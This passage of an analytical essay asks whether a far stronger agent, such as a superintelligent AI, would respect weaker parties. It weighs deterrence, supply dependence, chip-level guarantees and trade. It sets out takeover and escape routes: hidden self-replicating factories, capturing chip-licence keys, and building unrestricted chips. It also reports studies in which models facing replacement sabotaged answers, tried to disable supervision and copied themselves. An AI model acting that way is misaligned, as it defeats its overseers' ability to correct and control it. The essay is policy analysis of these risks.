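One reader replied that Cankaya's argument might hold for AI of roughly human ability but not for superintelligence. The reader said the argument depends on other agents surviving the attack, being able to punish the attacker, and being able to watch every place where it might prepare. A superintelligence could move some of its assets underground or into space, build more there, and attack once it had invented a weapon nobody was ready for. It would not need allies. It could strike sooner if it cared less about anything that retaliation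 could reach.

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd (2024) assumes that AI systems obey their owners and that more and more people own one capable of improving itself. Under these assumptions, someone eventually tells theirs to hide, become more intelligent and take over. Herd calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma played only once, which removes the usual reason to cooperate. He thinks that a handful of superintelligences under a few governments might coexist, "but not indefinitely".

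A commenter on Herd's essay objected that if the first attack wins so easily, a well-meaning leader could also use its AI to stop anyone else from building a dangerous system. Herd agreed, but he expects decent people to hesitate longer than ruthless ones before risking mass destruction.

Much depends on how long an agent could hide a growing industrial base. Suppose its secret factories begin with a millionth of the world's industrial capacity and double every month, while everyone else's capacity doubles every year. The secret factories would match the rest of the world after about 22 months. With a 10 percent chance of discovery each month, they would have about a 10 percent chance of staying hidden that long. If the monthly chance were 2 percent, they would have a 64 percent chance. An agent with a sufficiently good new weapon wouldn't need to wait for its industry to catch up, and one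 outside the monitored area might face almost no risk of discovery.

Cankaya's argument is strongest for agents of similar strength that can inspect one another's activities. Herd's argument requires a superintelligence to have a place to hide and either rapid growth or a decisive new weapon, and it isn't obvious that any would. But an agent that is already stronger than everyone else combined may not need to hide. The others could see its attack coming, prove who was responsible and still be unable to do anything about it.

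Suppose the attacker would gain 10 from breaking a boundary, the others have a 50 percent chance of catching it, and the agreed penalty is 30. If the others can always impose the penalty after catching the attacker, the expected penalty is 15, which is enough to deter it. If the attacker becomes so strong that they have only a 20 percent chance of imposing the penalty after catching it, the expected penalty falls to 3. Even perfect detection would raise that only to 6, which is still less than the attacker would gain.

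### Small arsenals against large ones

Weak states have nevertheless tried to deter much stronger ones. France developed a doctrine for this, which General Pierre Gallois called the deterrence of the strong by the weak. According to *French Nuclear Forces* (Hyland, 1985), France could deter the Soviet Union if it could inflict damage that outweighed France's value to the Soviets. President Charles de Gaulle said in 1963 that "deterrence is proportional to the stake". He also reportedly said that nobody lightly attacks people who can kill 80 million Russians, even if there were 800 million French and he could kill them all.

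The size of the attacker's arsenal matters in this calculation only if it helps the attacker prevent or limit the retaliation. France therefore concentrated on making retaliation hard to prevent. Fried reports in *What Has Really Changed in French Nuclear Doctrine* that at least one French missile submarine has been on patrol at all times since the 1970s. The president alone can order a launch, so France doesn't need an ally's permission.

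The threat must also be believable. If the Soviet Union had conquered a few villages, a French president might have doubted that defending them was worth the destruction of France. A stronger agent could exploit this doubt by taking many things, each too small to justify retaliation. France deliberately doesn't specify which interests it would defend with nuclear weapons, which makes it harder for an opponent to know how far it can go without triggering a nuclear response. France also reserves the option of a single nuclear warning strike before a full response.

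The Soviet Union never attacked France, but this is weak evidence that the French arsenal worked. American forces in Europe were also an obstacle, and Soviet leaders may never have wanted to invade. Better evidence is that several French governments with different politics trusted the doctrine enough to keep paying for it.

France has tried to keep its arsenal no larger than deterrence requires, a principle called strict sufficiency. CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech* points out that under this principle, France must build more or better weapons when an adversary's defences improve. In March 2026, President Macron announced the first increase in French warheads since 1992. The official figure had been below 300 (Barone, 2026, *More warheads, less transparency*), and Macron said France would no longer publish one. The French institute Ifri quotes him as promising that "no State, however powerful,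 could shield itself" from the arsenal.

Suppose deterrence requires ten warheads to get through. The weaker side must launch 100 if the attacker's defences stop 90 percent of them, 1,000 if they stop 99 percent, and 10,000 if they stop 99.9 percent. France may be able to keep up with the defences of rivals whose technology is similar to its own, but a weaker side whose opponent makes decades of progress in a year probably couldn't. A small arsenal could therefore restrain a richer state for decades but might stop deterring within months of a rapid takeoff, even if every warhead survives a first strike.

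A weaker side trying to deter an AI system acting for itself would have to threaten something other than cities, such as the system's chips, its power stations or the success of its plans. The weaker side might not know which of these the system valued.

### Needing something from the weaker side

A strong agent may hold back because it needs people to maintain its machines, or supplies that only others can make. It might lose these by attacking, even if no one retaliated. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could deliberately divide the production of advanced chips so that no bloc could make them alone. They add that already no state has a complete supply chain for such chips.

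The loss from having supplies cut off depends on how much they are worth and how long it takes to replace them. Suppose a strong agent receives supplies worth 40 a year and would need five years to learn to make them. If conquest gained it 100 but cut off those supplies, it would lose 200, twice what it gained. If it could replace them in two years, it would lose only 80 and end up 20 better off.

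Stockpiles have the same effect as faster replacement. An agent that had saved three years of supplies could attack immediately and run short for only two of the five years. It could also start building its own factories while still buying from the others. The weaker side would probably notice this, but it would have to respond early. The strong agent loses 200 if the weaker side cuts off supplies with five years of construction left, but only 80 if it waits until two years remain.

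A threat to stop deliveries is easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation, because a supplier loses only its sales by carrying it out. But some suppliers may keep selling, and the strong agent can threaten the others or seize their factories. Force is less effective at obtaining skilled work, since a captured engineer can work slowly or make mistakes that are hard to detect. A dependence on many people's skills should therefore be harder to break by conquest than a dependence on a mine or warehouse.

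Shared infrastructure may also protect the weaker side. An agent that shares data centres and electricity with its victims can't wreck the power grid without harming itself. This restrains only attacks that would damage the shared system, so the strong agent can still take the system over intact. It can also escape the restraint by building a separate power supply.

Herd expects robots to let AI systems work without human help fairly soon. In his scenario, a hidden AI system first sets up factories that can build more factories. If he is right, AI systems will depend on people only until such factories can produce everything they need, including chips. Chip factories now take years to build, though a much more capable AI might build them faster.

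Dependence can also disappear through ordinary business decisions. A company that replaces an unreliable supplier or an expensive worker has broken no agreement and may not plan to attack anybody. Weaker agents that want a stronger agent to keep depending on them would have to negotiate limits on its self-sufficiency as well as on its use of force. Each limit would make the stronger agent poorer, so it would be least willing to accept these limits when the weaker agents most needed them.

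### Retaliation that nobody has to order

Once a stronger agent has won, the losers may have little reason to retaliate. They would kill many people without getting anything back, and the winner might punish them for it. The stronger agent can predict this before it attacks, which makes their threat less credible.

A system that retaliates automatically could solve this problem. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that enough of the weaker side's weapons survive an attack and get through, and a 30 percent chance that its leaders would use them. The probability of punishment is then 12 percent. If a machine that works 95 percent of the time can give the order instead, the probability rises to 38 percent. Deterring an attacker with 100 to gain and 500 to lose requires a probability above 20 percent, so in this example deterrence works only with the machine.

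An automatic retaliation system would retaliate even after a false alarm. If the chance of a false alarm is 1 percent each year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is about 40 percent. The weaker side could reduce the danger by letting people cancel a launch, but an attacker could then try to deceive, threaten or replace those people.

An automatic system needs a precise rule for when to act. France can leave its opponents guessing about which interests it would defend, but a machine must distinguish an attack from an earthquake or a power cut. An opponent that learned the rule could try to take over gradually without triggering it. But the system wouldn't deter anyone if the weaker side kept all of it secret.

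Automatic retaliation removes doubt about whether the weaker side would choose to strike back after an attack, but it still needs sensors and weapons that the stronger agent can't disable. A system installed today would face an opponent that had years to study it and whose abilities kept improving. Unless the weaker side could keep upgrading the system, it would become obsolete, as any other arsenal would.

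### Limits built into the chips

Aarne and Petrie propose making some dangerous actions difficult instead of punishing them. Each AI chip would contain a small guarantee processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, a combination they call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. The processor could prove to others what the chip had been used for, or block computations that broke an agreed rule. Their report is part of a series for the British research agency ARIA.

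Aarne and Petrie distinguish two assurances that such chips might support. One is a balance of power guarantee, which would keep any state from getting too far ahead. The chips could enforce a limit on the computing power used to train a model, or states could agree to share their best models. Each bloc might also be able to switch off much of the others' AI computing, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a less explosive version of MAIM. They expect states would rarely use this veto, but it would give those falling behind something to bargain with.

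A sovereignty guarantee would let one state pull ahead while protecting the others from how it might use its lead. The leader could promise not to develop technology that would defeat their nuclear deterrents, or not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons. The guarantee processors might help show that its military drones would only be used for defence. Aarne and Petrie count this among their most speculative ideas, partly because an attack on an enemy's missile base can also be defensive.

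A leading state would prefer the sovereignty guarantee, since it could keep most of the benefits of its AI. Aarne and Petrie expect states that are behind to prefer a balance of power guarantee, and to demand one while they still have military and economic influence. If they accept a promise that covers only known weapons and someone later invents another kind, they would have to renegotiate from a much weaker position.

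The sovereignty guarantee is also harder to build into a chip. A processor can count the calculations in a training run, but it usually can't determine whether a research project on ocean sensors will someday reveal a submarine's position. That danger depends on what people or other machines do with the result. To check this, outsiders might have to monitor the leader's entire research system.

### Would the limits outlast a shift in power?

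Some hardware agreements would use chips only to provide information. States would use the chips to prove that they were following the rules, and if one stopped providing proof, the others would retaliate or abandon the rules themselves. This works among states of comparable power. If a far stronger agent stopped providing proof, the others would know that it had broken the agreement but could do little about it.

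Other agreements would have the chips enforce the rules directly. The chips would accept a change to the rules only if all the parties, or a large majority, had signed it cryptographically. A state that had become much stronger could not release its existing chips from the rules just by announcing that it was leaving the agreement. This arrangement depends less than the others considered here on the weaker side remaining strong.

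Aarne and Petrie still think agreements based on information would usually be more stable among rivals, because if one party cheats, the others can respond in kind immediately. With enforced rules, a state might secretly find a way to unlock its own chips while everyone else's remained locked. It could then refuse to sign any change that would unlock the others, and the rules would help it gain the dominance they were meant to prevent. Aarne and Petrie think enforced rules would be safer only if breaking the rules even briefly could give the cheat a decisive strategic advantage. They don't find this plausible at present, since the cheat might have to win within hours.

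In one model of when two rival powers would keep an agreement, a state values winning the race 1.5 times as much as the existing balance, and breaking the agreement first gives it a 75 percent chance of winning. Under these assumptions, a 10 percent risk of a catastrophe during the race could be enough to make both sides cooperate.

This result might not extend to a far stronger agent, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose an agent values the existing balance at 1, victory at 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe at 0. With a 75 percent chance of winning, breaking the agreement is worth 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.13, if there is no catastrophe. Cooperation is then better only if the risk of catastrophe is above 11 percent. If the agent's chance of winning is 95 percent, the risk must be above 30 percent for cooperation to be better. If it also values victory at 3, the risk must be above 65 percent.

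Enforced rules would also have to withstand attempts to remove them. Aarne and Petrie suggest passing every computation through two guarantee processors, one made by each rival bloc, so that the chip locks if their results differ. Several enclosures made by different blocs could protect the processors. But physical defences are harder to verify than software, and a far more capable agent might find a weakness that none of the designers knew about.

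The stronger agent could also try to capture the power to switch off chips. Suppose every chip needs a signed licence that expires each month, and the weaker side signs the licences. Destroying the weaker side would be self-defeating, because the stronger agent's own chips would stop working, so it would try to capture the signing keys instead. Suppose five states hold keys and it has a 20 percent chance of capturing each one, independently of the others. If any one signature is enough to keep a chip running, it has a 67 percent chance of capturing at least one key. If all five are necessary, its chance of capturing them all is about 0.03 percent, but any one of the five states can then shut down the whole world's AI computing. Aarne and Petrie mention the one-signature version, because it protects users from abuse by a single government.

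An agent could also make new chips without the restrictions. Aarne and Petrie note that a state able to make its own chips could gradually escape this way, though the others would have time to react. Suppose that in the first year it makes enough unrestricted chips to equal 10 percent of its restricted computing power, and then doubles production every year. It would have more unrestricted than restricted computing power before the end of the fourth year. Better algorithms could shorten this period, because the agent would need fewer chips for the same work.

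A divided supply chain would delay this escape by making it harder to build an unrestricted chip factory, and a limit on the chips would slow the research needed to replace the supply chain. The two measures together might last longer than either would alone. But the weaker side would have to use the extra time to catch up or secure a stronger guarantee, because a warning that the other agent is making unrestricted chips would help only if the weaker side could still stop it.

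## Would a far stronger agent have its own reasons to respect boundaries?

An agent might choose to leave the others alone even if nobody could punish it, cut off its supplies or lock it out of its own chips. The Foresight Institute hopes trading with specialists would be worth more to such an agent than conquering them. The agent might also care about its reputation, doubt it would win, want very little, or want to keep its word.

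### Trade compared with taking

Trade can benefit even an agent that is better than its partner at everything. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs an hour and charges $300. The lawyer still hires the accountant, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Economists say the accountant has a comparative advantage because she gives up less by doing the return, even though she is slower.

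An AI system might hire people for the same reason. If it is short of chips, any computing time it spends steering repair robots is unavailable for other work. People don't need AI chips to live, so it could pay them to maintain its servers and save that computing time. But if it is short of energy, Salib and Goldstein accept that it would do better to take the energy people use and repair the servers itself.

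In a discussion of *AGI will not make labor worthless*, one reader similarly argues that people have a comparative advantage "only in theory" if all the resources that keep them alive would produce more when spent on AI labour. Another replies that this assumes AI can fully replace people, which is "a very big if".

Even if people keep a comparative advantage, that shows only that trading with them is better than not trading. In the example, the lawyer can either hire the accountant or do the work herself, but a far stronger agent could also seize people's property.

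Suppose a strong agent gains 1 unit a year by trading with its weaker neighbours. If it took their land and energy instead, it would use up 5 units doing so and then gain 50 units a year. It would recover the 5 units in a little over five weeks. After ten years, conquest would have brought in a net 495 units, compared with 10 from trade. Trade would be the better choice over those ten years only if it were worth more than 49.5 units a year.

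The strong agent may not even lose the neighbours' work if it seizes their land. As *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out, a conqueror sometimes takes both the land and the labour. The neighbours could avoid a war by selling their land, but the strong agent has no reason to pay more than 5 units, the cost of taking it by force. They would then give up land worth 50 units a year for a single payment of at most 5.

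### Why people don't trade with ants

Grace (2023) disputes the common argument that advanced AI wouldn't trade with humans, just as humans don't trade with ants. She thinks ants could do useful work for people, such as cleaning pipes, digging tunnels, guarding crops against other insects and finding leaks inside walls. She estimates that a million ants could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for about $5 worth of sugar a day. People couldn't get this work by force, because they can only kill ants and take their crumbs.

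In Grace's view, people can't trade with ants because they can't tell the ants what they want or what they would offer in return. Even one simple message would help both sides. If people could tell the ants in a kitchen that they would find honey in the garden, nobody would need to poison them. AI systems can talk to people, so they wouldn't face this obstacle.

Grace concedes that people may eventually be less useful to AI systems than ants could be to people, though she sees no reason why this must happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful. Her argument gives good reason to expect more trade between unequal agents than the ant comparison suggests. In the earlier example, the gain from trade might be well above 1 unit a year, but the strong agent could still get 50 units from the land. A builder who could talk to ants might offer them something to move, but would probably still build on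 their nest.

### A game of attack and trade

Salib and Goldstein use a simple game to examine when trade could keep the peace between people and AI systems with different goals. At present, the law treats an AI system as property, so its owner may delete or retrain it at will. Each side therefore has a reason to disable the other first. They give the outcomes these values:

| People / AI | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
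|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| People leave AI alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Both sides would prefer peace to a mutual attack, but each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. A side that attacks gets 1,000 instead of nothing if the other attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other holds back.

A contract not to attack would be useless, because no court would survive to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AI systems the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damage. People could then buy a vaccine from an AI system and pay with computing time. If each exchange is worth 3 units to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack.

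Trade still requires trust, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack as well. If the two sides expect 1,667 exchanges, each must be 99.9 percent sure that the other will keep the peace. If they expect 2,000 exchanges, 50 percent is enough, and if they expect 10,000, about 4 percent is. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting the rights early, while doing so is still a sacrifice and is therefore a believable sign of good intentions.

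The result also depends on how patient the agent is. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than immediate ones, and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But if each exchange counts for 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. For the series to be worth more than 5,000, the discount must be below 0.06 percent per exchange. That limit is almost 20 percent a year for an agent that trades daily, but only about 0.7 percent a year for one that trades monthly.

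A more serious problem is that the model counts the gains from trade repeatedly but the spoils of an attack only once, even though captured land and power stations would also produce something every year. In the earlier example, an agent that gained 50 units a year from conquest and lost 1 unit a year from trade would remain better off however long it waited. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to become more valuable as AI improves, because an AI's time becomes more valuable. But better AI could also produce more from captured land.

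They claim their result only for AI systems of moderate power, a wide range around human ability in which an attack might succeed but would also be risky. A high-power system can reliably overpower humanity and may need nothing from it. If the first system to which people consider giving rights is like this, they write, "We are dead either way." Rights also make little difference to safety when a system has low power, because people can control it anyway.

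They expect this range to extend quite far, because war destroys some of what the sides are fighting over. If a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each would expect to get 40 percent by fighting. A side with a 95 percent chance of victory would expect 76 percent, so the weaker side could keep up to 24 percent in a peaceful deal. But if the stronger side were 99.9 percent sure to win and the war would destroy only 1 percent, the weaker side could keep only about 1 percent. An agent with a decisive strategic advantage could be close to this last case.

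The same rights might also help a moderate system become a high-power one, since it could use its income to buy computing power or weapons. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human supervision or investing in weapons, with heavy penalties for violations. These penalties could slow a system's growth while people can still punish it, but they could not restrain a system that is already too powerful to punish.

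### Who else is watching, and how sure is the agent?

If a strong agent robs a weak one, others may no longer want to deal with it. Suppose it would gain 50 units a year from the robbery but lose 80 a year in trade with other strong agents. It would then do better to leave the weak agent alone, even if nobody would use force to protect it.

But reputation only deters a strong agent from robbing a weak one if other strong agents care about the victim, or at least see the robbery as a sign of how the robber might later treat them. Russia, Prussia and Austria took land from Poland without losing one another as partners. A strong agent might similarly keep every promise to its equals and none to anyone else. If it can overpower the other strong agents too, it can take what they refuse to sell, and reputation protects nobody. It might still worry about equals it hasn't met yet, such as a civilisation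 in another solar system, but this is a very speculative basis for anyone's safety.

Doubt about the outcome is probably a more common reason for restraint. Suppose the Germany of 1939 found itself in the Europe of 1910. Its tanks and aircraft could defeat any army they met, but the factories of 1910 couldn't supply enough fuel or steel of the right quality to keep them going. Germany might conquer its neighbours before its supplies ran out, or its tanks might stop halfway to Paris. If the outcome is hard to judge even with hindsight, an agent that has never fought a war with its new technology can't be sure of the result either.

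How long doubt about winning deters an agent depends on whether its lead is growing. The agent in the example about the Foresight Institute's plan kept the peace as long as its chance of conquest was below 60 percent. If its chance is 55 percent now but will be 90 percent next year, it has only postponed the attack. But if its rivals will have caught up by then, its opportunity will pass without anyone having to stop it.

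### Wanting little, and keeping promises

An agent that wants only a modest amount has no use for its neighbours' land, whereas one that could easily spare the land may still want it. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky calculates that the Earth receives about 0.000000045 percent of the sun's light, so an AI system that collected the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth its share. He compares this with asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could afford it but would refuse, because he has no reason to give a stranger even that much.

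If Yudkowsky is right, an agent wouldn't leave people their sunlight merely because it would lose little by doing so. But because it would lose so little, even slight goodwill toward people could be enough. If the agent captured all the Sun's energy and set aside a billionth of it for people, that would be about twice what Earth receives now.

Modest goals are also less safe than they sound. An agent that needs only one power station may want a second in case the first fails, and may want to disarm anyone who could damage either. Salib and Goldstein explain the general problem, instrumental convergence, in which an agent may take steps such as avoiding shutdown because they are useful for almost any goal. An agent with modest goals is therefore safe for its neighbours only if it also accepts some risk of not achieving them.

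An agent that values keeping promises would respect a boundary even if it would gain by breaking it. *Comparative advantage and AI* gives a reason to hope that AI systems might have such values. Developers train language models to imitate people, so the models are not a random sample of all possible minds, and current ones show a surprising amount of empathy. It also acknowledges that nobody can be certain what would happen if the models became dramatically more intelligent.

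Salib and Goldstein describe two studies that provide evidence against this hope. Researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. Some of the models introduced subtle mistakes into their answers and tried to disable their supervision and copy themselves to other servers. The tests were artificial, but they suggest that a model can imitate human kindness and still work against the people in charge of it.

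Promise-keeping protects only those who have a promise, so weaker agents would need to obtain one beforehand. They would also have to word it carefully, because the stronger agent might follow the letter of an agreement and ignore its purpose. If that agent later designed a successor, the successor would need to respect old promises too.

An agent's modest goals and respect for promises depend mainly on how developers made it. They needn't weaken as the agent becomes stronger, though new training could remove them. The reasons based on trade, reputation and doubt about winning depend mostly on its strategic position: what others can offer it, whether it has equals and how likely it is to win. An agent that grows strong enough can lose all three reasons without any change in its values.

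### The American nuclear monopoly

From August 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it didn't use them to stop others from building their own. Its early arsenal was small, with about nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. A team of 39 people needed more than two days to assemble each one, and in 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry them.

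In May 1949, a committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. If every bomb reached its target, the attack might kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee didn't expect this alone to make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously hinder its army's advance into western Europe.

The monopoly didn't give the United States control of Soviet policy either. In 1948, Soviet-backed communists took power in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The American lead was therefore well short of a decisive strategic advantage in 1949, although a few more years of building bombs without a rival might have brought it closer.

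Some people nevertheless wanted to use the lead while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy the ability of any country outside its alliances to build atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of these weapons. The idea of attacking first persisted after the American monopoly ended. In 1950, the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to.

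American leaders had both moral and practical reasons to reject preventive war against the Soviet Union. In 1950, President Truman called preventive war a weapon of dictators. That year NSC-68, a secret policy paper, argued that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans, wouldn't force a surrender, and could leave Soviet forces in control of most of Europe and Asia. The United States had also sent most of its soldiers home after 1945 and would have struggled to occupy the Soviet Union.

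The practical reasons were so strong that we can't tell how much the moral ones mattered. The case is good evidence that a leader may hold back if it isn't sure of winning, but much weaker evidence about what a leader would do if it could win quickly and with little loss.

### Would every opportunity be taken?

Some writers on AI find it implausible that several agents could hold a decisive strategic advantage in turn without any of them using it to make its power permanent. If each holder independently has a 90 percent chance of holding back, the chance that five in a row do so is about 59 percent. If each has a 50 percent chance, it is about 3 percent. Even a peaceful holder might make its power permanent because it fears what the next one will do.

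Others expect a slow takeoff to produce several such opportunities that nobody takes, because each holder is unsure of its advantage until the advantage is gone. The American nuclear monopoly gives this view some support. In 1949, American intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949, so American leaders had about four years less than they expected.

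The two views differ mainly on how accurately the holder of a decisive strategic advantage would judge its own position. An AI system might estimate its chances better than Truman's advisers did. Better judgement would correct a mistaken belief in either direction about whether it could win. If the holder were certain of victory, only its own values would restrain it.

A far stronger agent could also use its advantage to create a balance of power instead of ruling. In 1946, the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work, and offered to give up its own bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until then. An agent with a decisive advantage could impose such a system without the others' consent, but they would have to trust it to disarm afterwards.
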